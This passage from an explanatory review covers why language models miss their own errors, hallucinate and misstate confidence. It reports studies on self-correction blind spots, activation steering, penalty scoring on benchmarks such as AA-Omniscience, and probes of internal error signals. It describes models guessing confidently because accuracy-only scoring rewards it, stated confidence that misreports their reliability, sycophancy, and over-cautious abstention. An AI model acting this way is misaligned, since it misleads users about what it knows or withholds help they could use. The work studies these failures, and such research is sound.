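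It may, however, suggest that something is wrong. Researchers at the company Essential AI examined this in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025). They gave partly trained OLMo-2 base models a flawed chain of thought with one of three endings: nothing, "Wait," or "Wait, I made a mistake". Accuracy after "Wait," closely followed a weighted average:

$$A_{\text{Wait}} = e \times A_{\text{told}} + (1-e) \times A_{\text{none}}$$

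Here *e* is how often the model pointed out an error after "Wait,", $A_{\text{told}}$ is its accuracy after the admission of a mistake, and $A_{\text{none}}$ is its accuracy with no prompt and no mention of an error. If *e* is 50%, $A_{\text{told}}$ is 60% and $A_{\text{none}}$ is 20%, accuracy after "Wait," is 40%. The word therefore raised accuracy to the extent that it led the model to treat the earlier text as mistaken.

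This is useful if the text is mistaken, as it always is in Self-Correction Bench. The benchmark contains no right answers, so it can't measure how often "Wait" leads a model to change a right answer to a wrong one. By the break-even formula, a very accurate model gains from such a prompt only if it hardly ever makes that change. The 89.3% reduction in the blind spot is therefore weak evidence that adding "Wait" to every answer would improve accuracy.

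In the experiments with OLMo-2, most models could correct at least some planted errors before post-training, and they corrected more as pretraining continued. Fine-tuning on corrections may therefore strengthen an ability that models have already gained in pretraining.

### The conversational-role direction

Tsui also looked for the effect of the role label inside two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. A model processes each token through a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Tsui recorded the activations *h* at the last token of each error, once with the error in the model's reply and once with it in the user's message, and averaged the difference over *N* examples:

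$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_{\text{own}}^{(i)} - h_{\text{user}}^{(i)}\right)$$

The result, *d*, is the conversational-role direction. Subtracting a multiple of *d* while the model processes an error in its own reply makes the activations more like those for an error from the user. This is called activation steering. If the role label suppresses correction, steering should make the model correct more of its own errors without any change to the text.

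Without steering, Llama corrected 1.9% of the errors in its own replies on GSM8K-SC. Subtracting the direction *d* once raised this to 3.4%, subtracting it twice to 13.5% and three times to 25.8%. Subtracting a random direction of the same size had almost no effect, and adding *d* reduced corrections to zero. Llama corrected 65.2% of the same errors when they were in the user's message, so steering closed only part of the gap. The direction came from GSM8K-SC but also worked on the other two datasets in Llama. In Qwen, it worked on PRM800K-SC but did no better than the controls on the trivial questions, where the blind spot was only 18%.

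At the highest strength, five times *d*, Llama's rate on the trivial questions fell from 48.6% to 27.3%. Llama also sometimes wrote the marker that opens a new model turn before correcting the error. This suggests that the direction may partly represent the end of a turn, which fits the objection that the two conditions differ in position as well as role.

"Wait" seems to work in another way. It moved the activations along the conversational-role direction by only the equivalent of 0.09 times *d* in Llama and 0.01 times *d* in Qwen, far less than the shifts that had large effects in steering. *The Self-Correction Illusion* also reports that activations from a model's final layer did not predict which errors it would correct. The role label clearly affects correction in the two models that Tsui steered, but it is not the only influence, and the full mechanism is unknown.

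### Higher confidence in a model's own answers

The role label has a similar effect on measured confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models were more confident in an answer to a multiple-choice question when it appeared in the model's reply rather than in the user's message. The increase also appeared on school mathematics, common misconceptions and questions without answer options, though it was smaller on average. For GPT-5.2, a commercial model, the increase on multiple-choice questions ranged from 7.6 to 22.2 percentage points.

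The direction of the effect is surprising because models also tend to agree with users, a fault known as sycophancy. If sycophancy were the main influence, the models would have been more confident in answers from the user. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest instead that the models treat having given an answer as a sign that it is right.

The "own" answers were not always ones the model would have chosen, because for each question the researchers placed all four options in the model's reply in turn and asked for its confidence in each. Since only one option can be right, the four figures should add up to 100%. They added up to between 198% and 315% when the options were in the model's reply, and between 135% and 243% when they were in the user's message.

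Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend showing a model its answer as if the user had written it before asking for its confidence. This improved calibration, but so would lowering confidence in every option, because three of the four options were always wrong. Their plots generally showed no clear difference between how confidence changed for right answers and for wrong ones. Presenting the answer as the user's evidently changes how much confidence a model reports, but these results do not show that the model gets better at telling which answers are right. In the percentage version, the question also changed from "your answer" to "the answer", so presenting the answer as the user's may not account for the whole difference.

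### Errors that models make themselves

Almost all of this evidence comes from errors that a researcher planted. A model may easily reject a planted error that it would never make, such as 1 + 1 = 3, because it has learned the correct answer. Its real errors are more likely to come from gaps in its knowledge. Tsui therefore also collected errors that three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models in the user's message.

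| Source of the errors | Model | Number of errors | Corrected in the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench (mathematics) | Qwen2 7B | 198 | 6.1% |
| ProcessBench (mathematics) | Qwen2.5 7B | 172 | 6.4% |
| ProcessBench (mathematics) | Llama 3.1 8B | 274 | 9.9% |
| RewardBench 2 (facts) | Qwen2.5 7B | 76 | 5.3% |
| RewardBench 2 (facts) | Llama 3.1 8B | 130 | 10.8% |
| RewardBench 2 (mathematics) | Llama 3.1 8B | 138 | 4.3% |

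The average blind spot of 64.5% does not mean that models could have caught 64.5% of their own mistakes. If a model left 100 errors uncorrected in its own replies but corrected ten of them when they came from the user, the formula would give a blind spot of 100%, even though the role label would explain at most ten of the 100 failures.

Tsui treats the range of 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. That bound may be too high, because a reworded prompt gives the model a new attempt, and some new attempts succeed by luck. Tsui did not compare rewording the prompt with asking the question again, and the lowest figure represents six corrections out of 138.

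The share could be higher elsewhere, because all three models were small and the test included only errors that they had not corrected while writing their answers. Some of the mathematics was also very hard. Without two sets of competition problems, the ProcessBench figures rose to between 10.5% and 12.5%. GPT-4 rejected 87% of its false claims in Zhang's experiment, where each claim was easy to check. The share of errors that a model can catch probably depends heavily on how hard they are to check, as it did for requested reviews.

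*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* reports a similar contrast between planted and real errors. Across 240 combinations of dataset and training stage, models corrected at least one planted error in 231 cases but at least one of their own in only 154. The test of their own errors was harder because it included only questions that every version of a model had answered wrongly. A single correction was enough for a case to count, so the 154 cases do not show that self-correction was common.

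For the small models in Tsui's test, the evidence supports unused knowledge as an explanation for roughly a tenth of uncorrected errors or less. The rest could reflect missing knowledge, or knowledge that relabelling does not bring out, so Huang's explanation may well account for most of them.

### Reasoning models and newer systems

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot in *Self-Correction Bench*, so they do use their ability to correct planted errors. They seem to gain much less from rechecking their own answers. According to *First Try Matters* (2025), the text reasoning models wrote after their first candidate answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of their tokens but improved accuracy by only 1.4% to 3.5%. They also rechecked more on easy problems than on hard ones. These gains exclude corrections made before the first candidate answer, so the total benefit of self-correction could be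 larger.

If a model overlooks errors because it produced the text, a review in a new session should find more of them. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. A review in the original session found 28.3% of the errors, and one in a new session found 27.1%. The new-session review raised fewer false alarms, but its overall score was not significantly better (*p* = 0.26). Song first reported a clear advantage, but revised the result after excluding a run whose records could not be verified. The new-session review did beat a second review in the original session, but the language of the review also differed between the two.

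The reviews missed more than 70% of the errors, with or without the original conversation. Song's result does not rule out a blind spot in Claude Opus 4.6, because Song explicitly asked the model to look for errors in every condition, and such a request may already have much the same effect as "Wait".

Newer models can correct some of their own mistakes when they review their work, but the benefit varies. *SIRIS* (2026) tests whether models can tell when errors in a simulator change the recommendation based on it. On review, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 wrong choices and changed 10 right ones to wrong ones, which raised its judgement score by 12 points. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and changed 15 right ones to wrong ones, which raised its score by one point. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol improved mainly by accepting valid recommendations they had first rejected.

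## The view that training rewards confident guessing

A model could have some sign that an answer is doubtful and still state it as fact if its training never rewarded it for holding back. Kalai and colleagues made this argument in 2025, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues revised it and added experiments in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They argue that pretraining makes some hallucinations (plausible falsehoods stated with confidence) unavoidable in a base model, and that the usual tests then reward later versions for guessing.

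### Errors from clean training data

False statements in the training text cause some hallucinations, but a base model would still make errors even if every document were true. The proof of this compares writing a text with judging whether a given text is valid.

Take a set of plausible texts, of which |*V*| are valid and |*E*| are errors. The judging test draws half of its items from the valid texts, as often as each occurs in the training distribution, and half at random from the errors. Any language model can take this test if a researcher counts a text as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|. The model's error rate when it writes then has a lower limit:

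$$\text{err}_{\text{write}} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here δ measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and their total probability in the training distribution.

The factor of 2 comes from the make-up of the test. Each error above the threshold accounts for 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability of more than 1/|*E*|, which is over twice as much. When valid texts fall below the threshold, a calibrated model must still put the right total probability on that region. The valid texts there can have a total probability of at most |*V*|/|*E*|, and the rest goes to errors.

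Suppose a person's birthday is missing from the training text. With no pattern to follow, the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model judges every date to be an error, which is correct for the 364 false dates and wrong for the true one. The true date makes up half of the test, so the judging error is 50%. With δ at zero, the formula gives a writing error of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which matches how often a random date is wrong.

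Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already linked such errors to facts that appear only once in the training text. They used Alan Turing's estimate that the share of a sample made up of items seen exactly once approximates the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The newer version of the theorem subtracts small corrections, which come to about one percentage point for a billion training examples. Capital cities appear so often that the theorem predicts no minimum error for them, and models rarely get them wrong.

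A model can also make errors where a clear pattern exists, if its design represents the pattern badly. A trigram model, an early type that predicts each word from the previous two, cannot determine whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because the pronoun it needs appeared before those two words. It must get at least half of such cases wrong. Similarly, letters are hard for a model to count when it processes text as tokens instead of individual letters. DeepSeek-R1 counted the Ds in DEEPSEEK correctly by spelling the word out first.

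The theorem allows for a finished product that does not hallucinate. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, but its δ is large. Pretraining pushes δ toward zero because a model with a large δ can still predict text better by rescaling its probabilities. Post-training has no such constraint, so confident errors that persist after it need another explanation.

### Why guessing wins on most tests

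Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns none, so answering is better whenever *p* is above zero. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Over 3,650 such questions, a model that guesses would score about ten points, while one that admits ignorance would score zero.

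Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies out of 10. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that does not help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair one with factual errors, so a hallucination could still score higher than an honest "I don't know".

They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, first with the ordinary question and then with an added instruction to guess if unsure.

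| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, ordinary question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, ordinary question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, instruction to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, instruction to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini on ordinary questions, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini was the more accurate of the two, so caution explains its lower score on ordinary questions better than a lack of knowledge does.

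GPT-5-mini could evidently recognise many of the questions it was likely to get wrong. With the instruction, it answered about 62 more questions in every 100 but got only about six more right, or roughly one in ten of the extra answers. It was right on 43% of the questions it had answered without the instruction. This difference is hard to reconcile with a complete inability to judge its own answers.

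The link from tests to training is the weaker part of the argument. Kalai and colleagues say, plausibly, that developers use benchmark scores to choose data, methods and models. The same arithmetic would apply even more directly to reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers. But in neither version of the paper did they train one model under two scoring rules and compare the results. Santosh Vempala, a co-author, described the 2025 work in a talk as "entirely theoretical", and the later experiments changed only prompts and scoring.

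### Scoring with penalties

The proposed remedy is to make a wrong answer cost more than an abstention. Let a right answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*. The expected score for answering is

$$S = p - (1-p)L$$

To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence threshold *t*, set *S* to zero at *p* = *t*. This gives *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*), and putting it back into the formula gives

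$$S = p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

The average score from answering is positive when *p*, the model's chance of being right, is above the threshold *t*, and negative when it is below. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model with a 60% chance of being right would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average and should abstain.

| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% | Expected score at 80% |
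|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

An examiner can get the same effect by giving *t* points for an abstention and none for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 0.75, abstaining earns 0.75 points, so a model should answer only if its expected score from answering is higher.

Penalties of this kind are old, and some school examinations have used them. Kalai and colleagues add a proposal to state the penalty in each question, which they call an open rubric, because a model cannot adjust to a penalty that it has not been given. They also want the main benchmarks to use such penalties, since a few specialist tests of hallucination have little influence when hundreds of other tests reward guessing.

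### What happened when models knew the penalty

The 2026 experiment tested a simple way to reduce hallucination. A model answered each SimpleQA question twice and judged whether its two answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and abstained if they didn't. The table shows the results when no penalty was stated. The shares of wrong answers were calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
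|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed more wrong answers than right ones in every model, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With open rubrics, it improved scores for all four models at every penalty from 0 to 9. At zero penalty, however, the researchers used a different procedure, where the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained.

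Stating the penalty helped even without the check. When the penalty for a wrong answer was 1 point, telling the model so raised Grok 4's average score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. This is direct evidence that incentives affect how often models guess. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. Either they overestimated their chances of being right or a tendency to answer outweighed the instruction, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

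### AA-Omniscience

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, included a penalty for wrong answers in *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark that many developers follow. The first version had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. Models had no search or other tools. They were told in the prompt that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer, but not that there was a penalty.

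If a model gives *c* right answers, *w* wrong ones and *m* partly right ones, and leaves *u* questions unanswered, the three main measures are

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+w+m+u}$$

$$\text{Index} = 100 \times \frac{c-w}{c+w+m+u}$$

$$\text{Hallucination rate} = \frac{w}{w+m+u}$$

The index runs from −100 to 100 and corresponds to a penalty of 1, or a threshold of 50%. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, including those where it abstains. It can be a misleading measure of how many false statements a user will see. A model with 90 right answers, 9 wrong ones and 1 abstention has a rate of 90%. A model with 20 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 60 abstentions has a rate of 25%, although it made more than twice as many errors.

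The first results, in November 2025, showed how little accuracy reveals about errors. The table combines the published figures with values calculated from them.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49 | −10 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39 | 0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 49% | 31 | 5 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22 | −6 |

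GPT-5 and Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy, but Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index because it guessed less. Claude 4.5 Haiku was far less accurate than GPT-5 but still had a better index. Among open models, larger ones were more accurate but did not consistently hallucinate less, which suggests that abstention depends on something other than knowledge.

The pattern continued into 2026. In April, Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%. In June, arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) quoted Artificial Analysis's figure of 86% for the model's hallucination rate. If both figures describe the same settings, the model gave wrong answers to about 37 of every 100 questions, which is 86% of the 43 it did not answer correctly.

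The June figures also include 48% for Claude Fable 5 and 36% for the older Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 was therefore more likely than Opus 4.8 to give a wrong answer when it didn't give a right one, but it did not necessarily make more errors overall. If Opus 4.8 failed to give a right answer to 50 questions out of 100, it would have made 18 errors. Fable 5 would have made fewer if it failed to give a right answer to 37 or fewer of the 100.

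Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of the benchmark in October 2026 and removed questions that had become too easy, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. According to *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest index, 67. These figures imply about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions. They also imply a hallucination rate of about 57%, meaning that the model gave a wrong answer to about 12 of the 21 questions per 100 that it did not answer correctly.

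Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 4.2%, the lowest among models that answer at least 45% of questions correctly. It therefore makes at most 2.3 errors per 100 questions. Its index is lower than Fable 5.2's because it gives fewer correct answers.

Which model is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. With a penalty of 9 points per error, the same answers would give Fable 5.2 about −29 points per 100 questions and Gemini 4 Carbon at least 24. A model told about the higher penalty might answer differently, which is the reason for open rubrics.

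A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, as having the lowest rate, at 1%. Gemini 4 Carbon is more impressive because it combines a low rate with substantial accuracy. Its results show that a capable model can learn to abstain, but they don't establish whether a change in scoring caused the improvement. Memorised questions probably don't explain recent scores in general, because 86 models scored about the same on the public and private questions.

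### Reporting doubt and detecting it

A penalty for wrong answers changes how confident a model should be before it answers, but does not by itself improve the model's estimate of its chance of being right. Suppose two models would each get 60 questions right if they answered all 100. The first can sort the questions into 50 with a 90% chance of success and 50 with a 30% chance. The second can only estimate its average chance, 60%. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses three, the first model should answer only the 50 easier questions, getting 45 right and five wrong for a score of 30. The second should abstain on every question and score zero.

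Ordinary accuracy would rate these models as equal. A penalty at least favors the one that can tell its good answers from its bad ones, which would give developers a reason to improve that ability, perhaps by training models to predict their own accuracy. GPT-5-mini's abstentions suggest that some models already have this ability to a useful degree. Kalai and colleagues add that recognizing one's limits can be easier than answering correctly. For example, a small model that can't read Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one that can read a little has to estimate its chance of being right.

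This view does not explain errors a model makes with high confidence. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 9. If a model estimates a 95% chance of being right on questions where it is right half the time, it will answer them and lose an average of 4 points per question. Better incentives during training could correct such estimates, but an instruction in the prompt gives the model no information about how accurate its estimates are.

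### The cost of caution

Penalties for wrong answers can also make a model too cautious. In the first AA-Omniscience results, a model that refused every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth out of 36. The highest abstention rate among the models tested was 58%. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could reduce the penalty to half a point, which would reward any answer with more than a one-in-three chance of being right. Some models, including some forecasting agents, already understate their chances of being right, and a heavier penalty would make that fault more harmful.

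For every 100 questions, the consistency check prevented 19 wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro but also removed 10 right ones. This trade-off is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least about half as much harm as a right one does good. For GPT-5, the check prevented 30 wrong answers and removed seven right ones, so the harm needs to be only about a quarter as large as the benefit.

Whether a guess is better than no answer depends on the user and the question. Someone trying to remember a film title may want a guess, while someone checking the weight limit of a lift would be better off with no answer than a wrong one. Open rubrics address this by stating the penalty for a wrong answer, but Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely specify a confidence threshold. A model that abstains well when the penalty is stated may still have to infer how much a wrong answer to an ordinary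 question would matter.

Users may also prefer something between an answer and a refusal. The AA-Omniscience grading instructions include a question about who proposed a thought experiment in philosophy. The sample reply is that the model does not know, but it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is correct, and many users would find the reply helpful, but the benchmark counts it as unanswered and gives it no points.

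## What a model's stated confidence measures

The three explanations differ on what happens inside a model when it gives a wrong answer. If models cannot judge their own answers, nothing inside them should reliably distinguish wrong answers from right ones. If they can but often don't, there should be internal signs of an error even when the text shows none. If training rewards confident guessing, changing the reward should lead models to report uncertainty that was already detectable inside them. Researchers have tested these predictions by comparing a model's stated confidence with its accuracy, its later choices and its internal activations.

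### Hard and easy questions

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. The strongest, such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, are now well behind the frontier. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, but nearly all were underconfident on science trivia and reading questions, which were easy for them. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models are more confident in answers labelled as their own, so the chat format may add to their overall overconfidence.

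One of the sets, LifeEval, varies the difficulty while keeping the task the same. The model receives a person's sex and minimum age, predicts the age at which the person will die, and states the probability that this prediction is correct to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the actual probability. For the one-year range, the models stated an average probability of 34.2%, compared with an actual 9.6%. For the 20-year range, they stated 80.5%, compared with an actual 92.0%.

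Psychologists have long observed this hard–easy effect in people, and noise alone can produce it. Suppose a model answers equal numbers of easy questions, where it is right 90% of the time, and hard ones, where it is right 50% of the time, but correctly classifies questions as easy or hard only 75% of the time. A quarter of the questions it classifies as easy are therefore hard, so it gets 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80% of that group right. By the same arithmetic, it is right on 60% of the questions it classifies as hard.

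If the model states these figures, it is perfectly calibrated. But on the questions that really are hard, its average confidence is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 80% = 65%, 15 points above its accuracy. On the easy ones, it averages 75%, 15 points below its accuracy.

A hard–easy pattern is therefore not enough to show that a model is biased. But noise does not explain all of Michael and colleagues' results. In LifeEval, the prompt states the range, so the models did not have to guess how hard each question was. The six chat models still adjusted their confidence too little, with a correlation of only 0.48 between stated confidence and actual probability, compared with 0.94 for the five reasoning models. Claude Haiku 3, an old chat model, stated about 80% confidence on average and hardly changed it with the range.

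### Results for newer models

Overconfidence in recent models depends heavily on the task. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested agents that answer questions from evidence. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated, though mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried among other material. GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence exceeded its accuracy by only 0.1 points.

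Models overestimate their success most on very hard tasks. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a frontier model chose open conjectures in geometry and estimated its chance of resolving each one. Its average estimate for 87 conjectures was 61.7%, but it resolved nine, or 10.3%. The estimates were still useful for ranking the conjectures. Coding agents also lowered their estimates too little on harder tasks. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder set. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, overestimated its rate by 38 and 41 points.

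Stated confidence can also be useless within a single task. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six frontier models to identify a teenager's writing. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to whether an answer was right or tended to be higher when it was wrong. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so a figure such as 90% was a better clue to which model had answered than to whether the answer was right.

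### Underconfident forecasts

Some models are underconfident. In *rTaste* (2026), AI agents designed experiments and forecast their results. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol gave probabilities that were too high on average, while those from Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 were too low. Although the agents had designed the experiments, their forecasts were not measurably more accurate than those of a separate model that saw only the source paper and the written plans.

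FutureSearch's *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* describes cases where a Claude Opus 4.6 agent gave probabilities that conflicted with its own analysis. Asked whether New York's 2025 mayoral election would draw more than 1.3 million ballots, the agent multiplied primary turnout by a historical ratio and got 1.34 million. It then called the ratio unstable and gave a probability of 25%. More than 2 million people voted. The agent also gave a UN ceasefire resolution an 8% chance of passing, and the resolution passed by the route the agent had described.

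These cases come from an audit of 130 of the agent's worst forecasts, so they cannot show that it was underconfident in general. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will sometimes give 8% to an event that happens. The audit also includes an error in the opposite direction, where the agent gave an 85% chance that the Argentine peso would fall by the amount the question required, but the peso fell by less.

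The agent gave the UN resolution an 8% chance, which means it was 92% confident in the wrong outcome. Most calibration studies would count this as overconfidence. FutureSearch makes the narrower point that the final number was sometimes a poorer guide than the reasoning above it. The hard–easy effect does not explain this mismatch. FutureSearch suggests that training against overconfidence might explain it, but did not test the idea.

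### Committing to an answer

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked whether a model's stated confidence reflects its chance of being right or its readiness to stand by its answer. A model answered a question and, in a separate step, rated its confidence. It then saw its answer again and chose either to commit, which would show the answer to a fictitious user, or to abstain, which would replace it with "I don't know". The prompt did not mention this choice until after the model had rated its confidence.

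Kumaran measured how well confidence predicted the choice and how well it predicted correctness, then took the difference:

$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{choice}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

Δ averaged +0.16 for stated confidence across 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and rating format. It was close to zero for token probabilities, which means they predicted both outcomes about equally well. Token probabilities also predicted correctness better in the four models that had no reasoning mode or had it switched off, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence.

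Four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2, had a similar gap for stated confidence. Token probabilities were less informative in these models, probably because a reasoning model has often reached its answer before it writes the final token. Stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities in four of seven comparisons. The study did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

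Even if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, it could still predict a model's choice to answer or abstain better than it predicts correctness. If a model abstains whenever its confidence is below 50%, its confidence will predict that choice perfectly, however poorly it predicts correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. In the non-reasoning models, the remainder still predicted the choice (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49, about chance).

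Stated confidence therefore seems to reflect something besides evidence about the answer. This may be a separate readiness to commit to an answer, or a stable but mistaken estimate of the chance of being right. A model with such an estimate would both state it and act on it, which would give the same result.

Kumaran also trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe applied just after the answer predicted the model's later choice with an AUROC of 0.94, before the model had received the prompt about committing. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66. The activations contained some information about whether the answer was correct, but much more about what the model would do next.

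The models used some of this information, since in every test they abstained more often when their answer would have been wrong than when it would have been right. But their threshold for answering could be low. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 3 27B was equally likely to answer or abstain at a token-probability confidence of 38.6%. It often answered when it was more likely to be wrong than right, as the incentive explanation would predict.

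### Training models to predict their accuracy

Models may have a better signal of error that they have never learned to report. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering, with accuracy defined as the probability a model gives to the correct option. Before training, the models' stated estimates had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics that the training had not included. Part of the increase may come from the change in method, because the later estimates came from a probe instead of the model's text.

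The trained estimates followed true accuracy only on questions close to the training data. Elsewhere they followed the consistency of the model's answers more closely. For a question with *M* options and answer probabilities *p*, this is

$$\text{Consistency} = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log M}$$

where *H* is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread. Consistency is 0 if every option is equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one.

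When Qwen3.5-9B trained on arithmetic, its confidence estimates for new arithmetic questions correlated 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. When it trained on medical questions, the correlations on new medical topics were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. Models that had learned to track their accuracy in arithmetic went back to tracking consistency on science and medicine.

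Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to the source of each signal. Training with an answer key teaches a model how well it does on particular kinds of question. Learning that it usually gets a certain type of sum wrong doesn't help it judge its answers about eye diseases. Consistency comes from the model's own probabilities, so it is available for every question. It is also a fair guide to accuracy, because a model that is good at a subject tends to give the right answer each time.

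But consistency, like agreement among repeated samples, cannot be used to detect a mistake that a model makes every time, because the formula does not depend on which option is correct. If a model gives 97% probability to the right option and 1% to each of three others, its consistency is 0.88. If it gives the 97% to a wrong option, its consistency is still 0.88, but its accuracy is 1%. On the medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate for random guessing, although its true accuracy was often close to zero.

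Larger models seem to have this problem too. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) compared Qwen2.5 and Llama models of different sizes on science questions. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, but consistent ones stayed about as common or increased slightly. An error from a larger model is therefore more likely to be one that repeated sampling will miss.

Yax's models had about 3 to 14 billion parameters, ran in compressed form and answered without a chain of thought. A reasoning model might find a repeated mistake by working through the question another way, which this experiment did not allow.

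### Signs of error in consistent answers

Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to detect its consistent errors from the inside, because a firmly held false belief can look the same as a true one. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) offers evidence against the strict version of this claim. It tested three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on financial questions and included only answers that a model gave in all eight samples. A probe separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.77, compared with 0.55 to 0.63 for the best single measure based on the model's output.

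The advantage was largest when a model had found the right figures but applied the wrong operation, such as adding instead of subtracting. A probe that read activations from before the model began its answer kept most of the advantage. Much of the signal may therefore reflect which questions tend to cause mistakes, rather than recognition of a mistake already made.

Such signals carry over to other data to some extent. Probes in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) reached AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.74 on one new dataset and 0.57 to 0.68 on another. But *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that most of the hidden knowledge probes appear to find disappears after a correction for bias in the model's output probabilities. The probes' remaining advantage over the model's answers was between 0.008 and 0.076. Models therefore contain some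 unused information about their errors, but these studies do not suggest that it is a reliable warning.

### Disagreement between models

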